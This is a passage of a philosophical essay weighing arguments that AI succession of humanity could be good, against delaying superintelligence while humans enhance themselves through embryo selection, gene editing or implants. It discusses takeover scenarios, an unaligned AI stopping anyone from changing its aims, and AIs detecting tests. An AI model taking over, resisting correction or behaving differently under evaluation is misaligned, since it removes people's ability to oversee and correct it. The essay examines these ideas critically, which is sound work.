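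Shiller's argument does not support launching a superintelligence soon. He assumes that we can choose what artificial minds are like and make them wise, caring and happy, which today's developers can't do reliably. Someone who accepts all his premises should therefore want developers to solve alignment and work out which machines are conscious before anyone launches one. Shiller says that people who find his conclusion absurd can treat the argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

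### Barnett's challenge to utilitarians

Barnett's argument is more modest, and it bears more directly on the choice people face now. He addresses total utilitarians, who take the impersonal view and count only well-being or satisfied desire as good. Many of them want to delay AI because extinction would waste an enormous future. Barnett replies:

1. For a total utilitarian, a being's species makes no difference to how much its well-being counts.
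2. If unaligned AIs drove humans extinct, they would probably build a civilization of their own, so the universe would not be empty.
3. We have no strong reason to think that those AIs would be less conscious than aligned ones, or that they would create fewer conscious beings.

Total utilitarians therefore have no simple reason to prefer a future under human control. Barnett thinks that, on their view, alignment research might be good, bad or roughly neutral. He still favours it because aligned AIs would probably protect people alive today from being killed.

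Barnett's third premise needs the most support. He argues that humans would not use the galaxy as utilitarians wish, because few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly bring conscious creatures into the world to use them, as farmers do with animals. Many people would rather keep a wilderness as it is than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. He expects that people with aligned AI would spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. They would then choose between conscious and unconscious AI workers mainly by which were cheaper to run, as unaligned AIs would if they were in charge.

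Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, suspects that people who would be happy with whatever AIs choose to do are picturing AIs as children. He thinks picturing them as corporations would be just as accurate. The future might then contain an automated PepsiCo that spreads from star to star, pursuing a machine's equivalent of profit. Barnett answers that even such a machine might be conscious and enjoy its work, and that we already think it matters whether people get what they want, even when all they want is an expensive watch.

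Nate Soares agrees with Barnett about whose lives count but expects a different outcome. *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?* (Grilo, 2023) quotes a passage in which he says he would count it as a win if strange minds filled the future with their own strange sort of fun. He opposes building superintelligence now because he expects it to leave the universe bleak, with no fun for anyone. His objection is a forecast about what AIs will want, so calling it speciesist doesn't answer it.

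We can compare an AI takeover with continued human control using invented numbers. Suppose a universe full of good lives is worth 100 and an empty one is worth 0. If AIs that took over today had an even chance of producing either, a takeover would be worth 50 on average. Suppose also that humans who kept control would eventually learn which minds are conscious, but would devote only a tenth of the universe to good lives. Their future would be worth 10, and a total utilitarian should prefer the takeover. If they devoted four-fifths of it, their future would be worth 80. The takeover would be worth less if careless AIs might create minds that suffer. With a 20% chance of a future worth minus 100, a 30% chance of an empty one and a 50% chance of a good one, it would be worth 30 on average.

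Much therefore depends on what people would do with vast wealth. One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* noted that some of the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, and guessed that this would increase. Barnett's pessimism fits how people behave when resources are scarce, but ten trillion stars would come to about 1,200 for each person now alive. It is hard to imagine what personal use most people would have for more than one.

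Barnett suspects that many who reject his conclusion really care about preserving the human species for its own sake. Someone with that aim, he says, would accept a 100-year delay in curing ageing, and billions of deaths as a result, to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He thinks this unfairly favours one species. But people can oppose an AI takeover without thinking about the species or believing that human DNA is special. A woman might oppose it because she hopes that her grandchildren will have grandchildren, and a scientist because she wants later scientists to finish her work.

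### Doubts about consciousness

Barnett's and Shiller's arguments both depend on artificial minds having experiences, or at least desires that matter morally. Barnett points out that octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness has evolved more than once, it may not be a rare accident. He adds that most leading theories explain consciousness by how a brain handles information rather than by what it is made of. Shiller similarly argues that if artificial parts can do everything neurons do, a machine built from them in the right arrangement would act as we do, and we would have much the same grounds for thinking it conscious as we have with animals.

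An octopus's behavior is better evidence of pain than a language model's words, because nobody taught the octopus to act as if it were in pain. A language model learns from human descriptions of pain, so it could write a convincing account of its suffering whether or not it felt any. Its developers can also train it to deny having feelings, so what it says about itself is weak evidence either way.

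Shiller calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created conscious minds. This doubt makes it risky to replace humans with AIs. Suppose a type of machine has a 70% chance of being conscious and, if conscious, would have a life twice as good as a human's. Replacing each human with one such machine would be 40% better on average, but there would be a 30% chance that nobody on Earth would ever feel anything again. There would be little reason to take that risk, since the machines could be built alongside humans while scientists studied whether they were conscious.

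Christiano also warns against confusing compassion for an AI with being happy to let it do whatever it chooses. A conscious AI could suffer, so we should care how we treat it, but it could also want something terrible. We may have a duty to protect it and still be right to restrict what it does.

### The comparison with parenthood

Sutton says that parents guide and teach their children instead of controlling them like machines, and that the same will be true of AI. Parents take a risk, because they can't choose their child's character and a few children grow up to be murderers, but nobody asks a couple to prove that their child won't become one.

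One child can do only limited harm, however. More than 100 billion people have been born, and none has killed everyone else. The worst tyrants needed enormous numbers of helpers, and they grew old and died. Societies survive dangerous people because everyone else greatly outnumbers them and is about as clever. A superintelligence might outwit everyone who tried to stop it, and it could run as millions of copies with the same fault.

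Children also inherit human nature. A commenter replying to Grilo suggested that concern for others may have evolved in stages. Our ancestors first helped relatives, then learned to remember who returned favours, and later to gossip, so anyone who cheated one person lost the trust of many. The commenter doubted that a randomly chosen AI would have gone through anything similar. Grilo answered that a superintelligence would presumably have learned from human data and so would share our values to some extent. Even so, parents mostly encourage feelings that a child is born able to have, while developers must somehow produce them in a machine.

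Anyone who took the comparison between AIs and children seriously would also have to object to much of what AI companies do. They train many versions of a model, keep the one that scores best on tests and charge for its use, and good parents wouldn't treat children that way. Hanson makes a related complaint about people who insist that AIs must be aligned, which he says means "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". But parents try hard to make their children kind, and we don't call a kind adult a slave. Building an AI that cares about people from the start resembles raising a kind child. Hanson's complaint would be fair if developers instead built a mind that wanted freedom and then held it captive.

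Parents also give up control gradually. They lend a teenager the car before they leave her the house, and they can take back the keys if she drives badly. If people built a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, they would give up control all at once.

### Taking humanity's side

Shiller compares our attachment to humanity with biases in favour of our own race or sex. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams rejected such comparisons. He thought the universe has no point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant; things matter from somebody's point of view, and we have only ours. Grau notes that Williams, in an earlier book, called "humanism" a more revealing name for this attitude than "speciesism".

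Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who study us closely and conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. He thought that once they had made their case, the only question left for a human would be which side to be on. The same reply would work against a superintelligence, or against Shiller. People may object to being replaced without first proving that they are the best possible use of the Earth.

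In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau defends Williams against Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer. Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary and that favouring one's own species is more like racism than Williams admits. This is a fair worry, since a racist could also say that he sees the world only from his own point of view and has chosen his side. Loyalty also has limits. A father may rescue his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's, but he may not burn down the stranger's house to keep his daughter warm. Similarly, if conscious AIs already existed, being human would not entitle us to torment them.

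Loyalty to humanity is easier to justify before such AIs exist. If we never create them, we have not killed or enslaved anyone, and most people think couples do nothing wrong by having no children. Hanson argues that because advanced AIs are not yet our rivals, we have no reason to oppose them. But people can most easily avoid a conflict without hurting anyone before a rival exists.

### Keeping the choice open

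Christiano takes AI successors more seriously than most people who work on alignment. In 2018 he defined a good successor as an AI he would rather hand control of the world to than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI. He guessed, with great uncertainty, that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover only about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it.

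Yet Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was *probably* a good successor, because an aligned AI keeps more options open. Humans with an aligned AI can keep thinking and still hand over the world in a hundred years, but if they hand it over now and regret it, the AI may not give it back. Grilo asked why an unaligned AI would keep fewer options open, since it might also keep reflecting and improve its values. It might, but humans would then be relying on an AI whose aims they had failed to set, and if those aims were bad, it would have strong reason to stop anyone from changing them.

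This argument doesn't depend on humans being special, so it should appeal even to people who think that AIs may one day deserve the world more than we do. Grilo leans towards thinking that a superintelligence would be good for the universe even if it took power from us. But he does not want to speed up AI, because he expects that making a superintelligence care impartially about everybody would be harder and take longer than making it share human values. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, a LessWrong post, argues that we should not rule out every possible form of successionism today, and people who keep the choice open don't have to rule out any.

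Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then writing as if this established the reckless claim that the kind we are likely to get is good. He adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone trying to bring about a succession now would mainly have to use force or trickery. If humanity does later choose to hand over the world, he wants it to be much wiser by then than we are now, and he thinks people are still nowhere near as wise as they could become.

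## How far humans could be made more capable, and how fast

People will need time to become wise enough to decide about successors, or capable enough not to need them. Some ways of raising human ability already work, while others may never work. Anyone who proposes them as an alternative to superintelligence has to show how large the gains would be and how long they would take.

### Schools, institutions and AI advisers

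Education has already made billions of people more capable. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of school raised IQ by about one to five points. IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Average scores also rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, too fast for genetic change to explain. But some of that rise probably came from better food and schooling for people who had lacked both, and the rise has since slowed or reversed in several rich countries. Nobody knows how to teach an ordinary student to think as well as the best mathematicians.

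Better institutions help people use the ability they already have. For example, a government may make fewer mistakes if it lets independent experts test its plans. Such reforms can start immediately, but the next government can undo them. Nobody has a good estimate of how much wiser these reforms could make a society.

AI can help too. In *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish improving a person's abilities from giving that person a tool. A calculator does the multiplication for you and leaves you no better at arithmetic. Most AI advisers are tools in this sense. A doctor who used Microsoft's diagnostic system would get far more of the hard cases right but might be no better at diagnosis without it. Erler and Müller also describe proposals for moral advisers. One kind would work out what a person's own values imply. Another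 would ask probing questions, as Socrates did, which might improve the person's reasoning.

AI advisers are available now and improving quickly, but they can mislead people, for example if the company that sells one programs it to favour its business partners. They are also of limited use as preparation for superintelligence, because they improve only as AI does. An adviser that could find the flaws in the best human plans for controlling a superintelligence might be nearly superintelligent itself.

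### Choosing among embryos

During fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos and transfer one to the womb. They can take a few cells from each, read the DNA, and add up the effects of thousands of small genetic differences to get a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. The parents can then pick the embryo that scores highest. Live Science (2026) lists Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as companies that sell polygenic selection.

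The expected gain is

gain = s × e(n)

Here s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and e(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos lies above the average one.

Each additional embryo adds less than the one before, because very high scores are rare. The best of two embryos is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54. Doubling the figure for ten would take almost 600 embryos. For large n, the average advantage of the best of n embryos, e(n), grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of n.

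The value of s depends on how well the score predicts IQ. Siblings show half the genetic variation of the whole population, so if a score explains a share R of the differences in IQ, s is 15 × √(R/2). R must come from comparisons within families, because a score's accuracy among unrelated people can partly reflect differences in their upbringing. According to a UC Davis magazine article, one score for education explains about 15% of the differences in schooling among unrelated white Americans but about 5% among siblings.

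*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) started much of this discussion by estimating that picking the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 IQ points. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), the estimate set s, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among a couple's embryos, at 7.5 points. That value requires a genetic score that explains half of the variation in IQ, and no score has come close.

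Later estimates were lower. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit for ten embryos at 9 IQ points, using genetic evidence from 2016 and 2017. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at about 6, on the grounds that even an ideal polygenic score of the usual kind would explain only 14% of the differences in IQ within families. The best score at the time explained 4.9%, which gives about 3.5 points by the same formula. *How to Make Superbabies* reports that one company's service was enough to gain 3 to 7 points, depending mainly on the number of embryos.

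A commercial developer has since reported a score that correlates at about 0.45 with general mental ability within families, after correcting for the unreliability of short tests. That makes s about 4.8, which is above the supposed ceiling, though without the correction s would be slightly below it. The developer has kept its exact method secret, so outsiders can't fully check the result. The table applies the formula to all three values of s.

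| Embryos to choose from | 2014 assumption (s = 7.5) | Score that explains 14% (s = 4.0) | Recent commercial score (s = 4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 2 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 9 points | 5 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 10 points | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 24 points | 13 points | 15 points |

Few couples get ten healthy embryos, and the one with the best score may not lead to a birth, so a realistic gain today is probably about five IQ points. *Science fictions* notes that when someone takes an IQ test twice in a month, the two scores differ by 8 points on average.

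Small gains can still matter for research, because they can greatly increase the number of exceptional people. If every child gained seven IQ points and the spread of scores stayed the same, about four times as many people would score above 145. If only one child in a hundred gained them, that number would rise by about 3%. The children would need about twenty years to grow up, so those conceived in 2027 would start to contribute in the late 2040s.

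### Larger genetic changes

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. They thought iterated embryo selection could do much more. Scientists would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos and repeat. Each round would take about six months, because nobody has to be born and grow up between rounds. If each round gained seven IQ points, seven rounds would gain about 50 points in three and a half years.

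That sum holds only if useful genetic variation doesn't run out and the scores still work for combinations of genes that no living person has. Scientists can't yet make usable human eggs and sperm from stem cells. If they learn to, many couples may dislike the result, because avoiding inbreeding would probably require many donors, which would make a child less closely related to the parents raising it.

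Gene editing would instead change an embryo's DNA directly. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, think it may be possible in about thirty years to edit tens or hundreds of the variants that cause common diseases. In their model, changing ten variants lowers the lifetime risk of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1% and of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. The risk of major depression falls proportionally less, from 15% to 9%.

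Visscher and colleagues did not model intelligence, which would probably be much harder to change. They say that a single variant typically shifts a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. At that rate, a gain of 30 points would take at least 200 edits, each to a variant that affects intelligence rather than one merely found near it. In their model of coronary artery disease, editing ten variants thought to cause the disease cuts the risk more than thirtyfold, but only about tenfold if two of them turn out to have no effect. Editing tools can also cut DNA in the wrong place, and a variant that protects against one disease may promote another.

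If editing is ready in thirty years and the first children need another twenty, this route would produce its first researchers in the 2070s.

### Brain implants and copied brains

Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. A brain-computer interface records brain activity and passes it to a computer. Paralysed people have used implanted electrodes to control tablets and robotic arms with their thoughts. Elon Musk hopes that such devices will one day give people superhuman intelligence, but Erler and Müller say it is much less clear how they would do that. Surgery to implant a device can cause bleeding, infection and brain damage, and a hacker might take over the device.

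Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who works on human enhancement, doubts that methods of enhancing adults will be faster than genetic ones. In his *FAQ*, he argues that billions of living people provide natural evidence about which genes matter, but nobody has comparable evidence about what would make an adult brain cleverer, so researchers would have to try something, wait months or years, and try again. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility that children's brains have. He thinks each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes in a brain implant could take several years, and that it might take several such increases to make anyone much more intelligent.

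The most radical proposal is to copy a brain into a computer. Scientists would scan it finely enough to record its cells and connections, then run a simulation of it. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each cell behaves. Benson-Tilsen thinks copying would work eventually, but he expects it to take longer than the genetic methods and considers it very dangerous. People could duplicate a copied mind and speed it up like any other program, so it would raise many of the same worries as a superintelligence.

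### More capable humans first

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares still favor waiting to build superintelligence. They say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, and that a future locked forever into twenty-first-century values sounds dystopian. But they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They argue that rushing would destroy the benefits, because a superintelligence built with today's understanding would kill the patients it was supposed to save.

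For people dying now, they recommend faster medical research, narrow AI tools and brain preservation. No doctor has revived anyone preserved this way, so brain preservation is also a gamble, but it puts only the patient at risk.

Their plan includes enhancement because they think alignment is too hard for people as they are. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure with a superintelligence might kill everyone. Researchers would have to foresee the problems by thinking, which is where greater intelligence should help most. According to Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Yudkowsky's main hope is that very smart people would solve alignment during a halt on AI.

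Waiting thirty to fifty years makes sense if launching superintelligent AI now would almost certainly kill everyone. It is much harder to justify to someone who puts the risk at 10% and cares only about people now alive. In Bostrom's basic model, that person should launch immediately if the risk falls by 10% a year, though longer lives would make waiting more attractive. Waiting is easier to justify to people who also count future generations, because they lose far less from a delay.

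### Would smarter people make AI safer?

More intelligent people could also build a dangerous AI sooner. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead*, Benson-Tilsen spent seven years working on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and concluded that he wasn't smart enough to solve it. He thinks nobody else today is either. In 2025 he wrote one essay on why smarter humans might lower the danger from AI and a second on why they might raise it.

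Benson-Tilsen starts with a test that Bostrom helped devise, asking whether making people less intelligent would lower the risk. He says it wouldn't. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the safest one, so raising it would probably help. The weak point is his claim that lowering intelligence wouldn't reduce the risk. If everybody were 30 IQ points less intelligent, they would be worse at dealing with many problems, but they probably wouldn't be close to building a superintelligence.

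His other arguments are better. Doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, an AI that does what people want is harder to design than one that doesn't, so extra intelligence should help careful developers more than careless ones. People might also have less reason to gamble on superintelligent AI if millions of geniuses were already working on problems like cancer. And AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings if most of the people giving them were clearly smarter and better informed than the researchers themselves.

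*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the opposing case, although Benson-Tilsen does not believe every argument in it. The research that depends most on brilliant ideas would speed up most, including theoretical work on new kinds of AI, which one person can do on an ordinary computer and governments can hardly police. Lawmaking would speed up less, because it depends more on patient persuasion and most legislators would have been born too early to benefit. AI companies would offer clever graduates a lot of money, and those graduates might be no wiser than anyone else. Benson-Tilsen compares them to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without the self-control.

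Alignment may also gain less from extra talent than ordinary AI research does. Many moderately clever people can improve an AI system at once by trying different ideas and seeing what works. Alignment researchers often need one result before they can look for the next, and they can't yet experiment on a superintelligence. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) raised this worry about iterated embryo selection and said it was unclear whether the technique would help or hurt.

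Even if enhancement sped up AI development and alignment research equally, alignment might still come too late. Suppose people would need 40 years to build a superintelligence and 60 to learn how to align one. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, they would need 20 and 30 years, and alignment would still come 10 years after the superintelligence. But if a halt stopped anyone from building one until they knew how to align it, enhancement would bring a safe superintelligence forward by 30 years. So whether smarter humans would lower the risk depends largely on whether somebody can hold AI back while they work on alignment.

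One reader of the second essay pointed out that millions of people are already more intelligent than most of those who worry about AI, and almost none of them are doing anything about it. The reader concluded that good judgement about such dangers has surprisingly little to do with IQ. This is a serious objection, since enhancers can select only for what they can measure, and nobody has a good test of wisdom. Benson-Tilsen answers that if enough people have enhanced intelligence, some will be wise by chance. He also argues that good judgement is partly a difficult mental task, which more intelligence should make easier.

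### Parents and children

Enhancement could also widen inequality. Rich families could buy it first, and it would work better for people of European descent, because most genetic studies have used them. The developer of the commercial score reports that it keeps about two-thirds of its effect in African American children. Visscher and colleagues warn that gene editing could also deepen inequalities in health. Governments could pay for everyone's treatment, as some already do for fertility treatment, but they can't quickly make up for decades of missing data on people of other ancestries.

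Unequal access also matters to the argument about AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would help the majority restrain a reckless few if it were widely shared, but might make a small group harder to restrain if only that group had it. He therefore assumes that everyone will have access, which would take a lot of public money and more trust than most governments now have.

Wide access to embryo selection would also put pressure on parents to use it. If most of a child's classmates came from selected embryos, parents who preferred to conceive naturally might feel that they were letting their child down. Much of the advantage parents paid for would then cancel out, because a university with 1,000 places would still have 1,000 places if every applicant's IQ were seven points higher. Society could still gain from the discoveries that more capable people made. Some governments might compel people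 to take part, especially if they saw enhancement as a race with a rival country.

Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, worries most about parents' expectations. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of about 0.5, as they typically do, even a child chosen from ten embryos with the commercial score would be less intelligent than a sibling from a randomly picked embryo about three times in ten. Parents who have paid for a clever child may push a disappointing one too hard, and the child may resent it. A child conceived to help save the world from AI might also reasonably want to do something else, such as play the violin.

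Raising intelligence may also cause physical harm. Ishii cites 2022 research that linked higher intelligence to a greater risk of Parkinson's disease. A child born from a chosen embryo has little reason to object to the choice, since a different choice would have produced somebody else. Editing is different, because the child would probably have existed anyway, and a botched edit would leave that child worse off. This is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence of safety for editing embryos than for choosing among them.

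By Ishii's reading, the United States allows polygenic selection, Britain forbids it, and most of the other eight countries compared probably don't permit it. Ishii recommends that governments consider a ban, with possible exceptions later for serious diseases. But parents already choose schools, tutors and neighbourhoods for their children, and a gain of five IQ points is no larger than a good education can bring. The ethical objections to a gain of fifty points are stronger, but there is also a stronger case that it would help with alignment.

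### The wait

The most obvious objection is that AI will arrive first. Benson-Tilsen accepts in the *FAQ* that genetic enhancement will be almost useless if AI able to take over the world arrives within fifteen years, but he doubts that anyone should be confident it will. He argues that AI systems got most of their abilities by copying what humans have written and still lack much of the human capacity for new ideas. This argument looks less convincing now that an AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no human proof to copy.

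He also argues that enhancement is worth hastening even if AI probably comes first. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a fatal AI arrives, and that enhanced humans could end the danger in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that the AI would have arrived between those dates:

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

If the yearly chance of extinction is 10%, hastening enhancement by ten years lowers the total risk by about 1 percentage point. Such benefits are large if the alternative is extinction, but they depend on humanity surviving for 40 years, which has only about a 13% chance at a yearly risk of 5%. At a yearly risk of 20%, which many people in the industry would not consider high, hastening enhancement by ten years lowers the total risk by only about 1 in 8,000.

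More money could shorten the wait. One estimate in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* was that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five or ten years. Adding twenty years for the children to grow up gives 25 to 30 years at best, with no time allowed for safety trials or for many parents to choose the technology.

Everyone who puts enhancement first therefore needs a halt on superintelligence that lasts decades. Benson-Tilsen agrees that securing one is a top priority, but he asks what people would do with it, since a pause in which nobody gets wiser only postpones the danger. The halt would have to cover every country that could build a superintelligence, including any that secretly wanted to be first, and survive many changes of government. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 55% chance of lasting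 thirty years and 36% of lasting fifty.

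## Becoming more intelligent or building a separate intelligence

Suppose the halt lasts and people go on enhancing themselves for centuries. Their minds would end up as far beyond ours as any superintelligence a company might build. If superhuman minds will run the world either way, does it matter whether they grew out of human lives or were built by engineers?

Hänni, who would ban artificial general intelligence for at least a hundred years, thinks it matters a great deal whether humans become more intelligent or build a separate intelligence. In the note *On seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, Hänni proposes that humans keep growing more capable for a very long time, perhaps forever, and decide the future "from inside human life". Hänni opposes building a separate system more capable than humanity, which would "design human affairs from the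 outside", but makes one exception for artificial minds that are simply smarter versions of individual people.

### Hänni's argument

Hänni makes the case across several notes. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Thinking has no natural end. Capable minds will always find more worth understanding, and better ways to think.
2. A mind that keeps growing must keep judging which changes to itself are good, and no formula written in advance can do this for it.
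3. After a million years of growth, the world will contain valuable things that we could not recognise today, so we can't judge it by how it would look to us.
4. We must therefore judge it largely by whose understanding would guide the decisions along the way.
5. Human understanding, developing in its own way, is more likely to lead to things worth having than the aims of an alien mind.
6. So humans should keep growing, and should not build a separate mind more capable than themselves for a long time, and maybe ever.

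In *Thinking (ever better) will continue*, Hänni defends the first premise. Hänni doubts that reflection and enjoyment would be separate periods, because much of what advanced minds enjoy is working on hard problems. Some people instead picture humanity reflecting for perhaps 100,000 years, more or less settling ethics, and then enjoying the results. Hänni guesses that, at the 2024 pace, the end of thinking is more than ten billion years away. The premise matters because if growth did have an end point that every clever mind reached, both routes might lead to the same place.

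The third and fourth premises answer an objection based on imagined videos from two distant futures. In one, alien AIs have replaced everybody. In the other, humans have spent a million years growing into what Hänni calls galaxy-beings. Both videos would look bizarre and fairly meaningless, so why prefer the second future?

Hänni replies first that some of our projects, such as teaching, friendship and the effort to understand things, would visibly continue in the human future. A modern species usually shares more with its own ancestors than with the other species that lived alongside those ancestors. A whale looks more like a shark than like the four-legged land animal it descends from, but it still breathes air and nurses its young. This comparison is a weaker argument against an AI trained on human writing, because that AI's ideas branched off from ours only recently.

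Hänni adds that people want their own culture and laws to guide what happens, and want this for its own sake. But the main reply is that we expect our own ways of thinking to get things right, and a video is poor evidence of whether they did. A medieval monk watching a physicist at a whiteboard would see only scribbles. To judge the galaxy-beings fairly, we would have to work through their decisions in order, hear the arguments and become clever enough to follow them, which might take a million years.

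Hänni admits that someone who did all that thinking alone would probably still find the galaxy-beings' world quite bad compared with what it could have been. They would also find other isolated versions of their own reflection silly. Similarly, a child might grow up to be a mathematician or a composer, and either adult might think the other life would have been much worse. Even so, Hänni says, people choosing now should expect "a great deal of incomprehensible coolness in a human future" and mostly worthless nonsense in an alien one.

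The admission makes the fifth premise harder to defend. If some futures are better than others regardless of what anyone comes to think, reflection is an unreliable way to find them when it can take one person down paths that end in mutual contempt. If each path instead sets its own standard, an AI will approve of its future just as the galaxy-beings approve of theirs. Hänni rejects relativism but also denies that people have ready-made values hidden inside them. On Hänni's view, we form our values by thinking carefully, partly with other people. That explains why our own thinking should count for us, but not why it would turn out better than an AI's.

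The premise is more convincing as a bet. We have to choose by our current standards, and by them, a path that starts from human concerns and revises them for reasons people find good looks safer than one that starts from unknown concerns. How much safer depends on how alien the AI is.

Hänni also warns that looking at whole worlds from outside can make people forget what they care about. For example, a woman may badly want a family without having a view on how good it is for the universe to contain a being with a family. This is a fair warning about thought experiments, including the next one.

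### A thousand small changes

Maria is a teacher in a future where medicine has ended ageing. She undergoes a small enhancement once a year for a thousand years. She wants each one beforehand and is glad of it afterwards, and her friends do the same. Meanwhile, a company trains a new mind on everything humans have written. After a thousand years, the two minds are equally capable. To make the case as hard as possible, suppose they also have the same values and would make the same decisions.

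On an impersonal view, then, there is no reason to prefer one over the other as ruler of the galaxy, and they differ only in how they came to rule it.

Maria may still be working on questions that puzzled her as a young woman and keeping promises she made to friends. The AI could take over some of this. A cure works equally well whoever discovers it, so the medical researcher's project could continue on either route. But Maria can't hand over a friendship or the raising of her daughter, because she wants to take part in them herself. Continuity therefore matters morally for some projects and hardly at all for others.

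Maria has also agreed to every step, but she might not have agreed to the whole change at the start. A man may accept twenty promotions, each with slightly longer hours, and end up barely knowing his children, an outcome he would have refused at the start. Approval afterwards is even weaker evidence, because the change itself can produce it. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post about enhancement through brain implants, describes a patient whose electrode happened to stimulate an erotic circuit. She kept pressing the button until she was neglecting all her obligations.

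Maria's approval therefore counts in much the same way as consent to surgery. It matters because it is her life, but much less if she could not understand the change or if the change itself produced her approval. The AI's training involves no comparable consent, since engineers adjust the AI an enormous number of times and the people who will live under it approve none of the adjustments.

The last difference is that Maria's friends changed with her. They could argue with her, adapt to her and persuade her to adapt to them, and lawmakers could learn from slightly enhanced people before dealing with greatly enhanced ones. Such gradual change is valuable to everyone affected, but a company could also release an AI in small stages and let society respond to each. The main advantage of human growth here is that it would leave more time between stages.

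If the two minds had the same values, these differences would matter mainly to the people who lived through the thousand years. In practice nobody could be sure of that, so Maria's history would also be useful as evidence of her values. Her neighbours would have watched her keep promises for centuries, including some that required great sacrifice. An AI's good test results are weaker evidence if it can detect that researchers are testing it.

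### Whether growth would end what we value

The philosopher Nicholas Agar would say that Maria has gone much too far. He accepts moderate enhancement, up to roughly the best that humans can now achieve, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond that. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, lists Agar's yardsticks as Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years. Agar (2010), in *Humanity's End*, argues that which experiences are valuable depends partly on one's species, so humans have a strong reason to remain human.

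Agar's most vivid illustration comes from the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truly Human Enhancement*. Aliens take over people who are asleep. The victims keep all their memories but have the aliens' values and identify with them completely. None of them would complain, so Maria's satisfaction afterwards can't reassure Agar.

It doesn't help much that her changes were small, because small changes can add up. A man who loses one hair at a time eventually goes bald, even though no single loss makes him bald. If Agar is right, both routes end human life as we value it, though Hänni's takes longer.

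The example of growing up partly answers Agar. A six-year-old who loves hide-and-seek will lose most of that delight, but adults don't usually wish they had stayed six. Their standards have changed too, yet we don't think aliens have taken them over. Agar could respond that billions of people have grown up and told us what adult life is like, whereas nobody has lived a radically enhanced life.

Blackford takes a middle position. Radically enhanced people would judge their lives by standards we don't share, so he thinks we may have to decide by our present desires and values. These include some willingness to let our values change, which is often enough for everyday choices. He doesn't think it is quite enough for a change this large, and sees some reason to proceed gradually. He also cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who suggested in an exchange with Scheffler that we might prefer an eternal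 life to a human one.

Agar gives each person a good reason to hesitate before becoming more intelligent, and perhaps to stop at Einstein's level. He gives a weaker reason to forbid others from going further if they understand what they are giving up. His argument is strongest against an AI launch that would transform everyone's life at once, because then nobody could stop halfway.

### Whether it would still be Maria

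Some people would object that the being at the end is no longer Maria. Parfit thought such questions matter less than they seem to. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons putting each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. The man can't be identical to both, since they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. But what happened to him is not as bad as death, because we would say he had survived if only one half of his brain had.

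Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, meaning the memories, intentions, beliefs and character that carry over from one time to a later one. Each stage of a life can be closely connected to the next even if few links connect the first stage directly to the last. Suppose each enhancement preserves 99.9% of Maria's direct links to her original self. After a thousand enhancements, 37% remain. If each preserves 99%, only about 0.004% remain. The size of each step therefore matters a great deal, and Parfit thought it could be reasonable to care less about a future self to whom one is only weakly connected.

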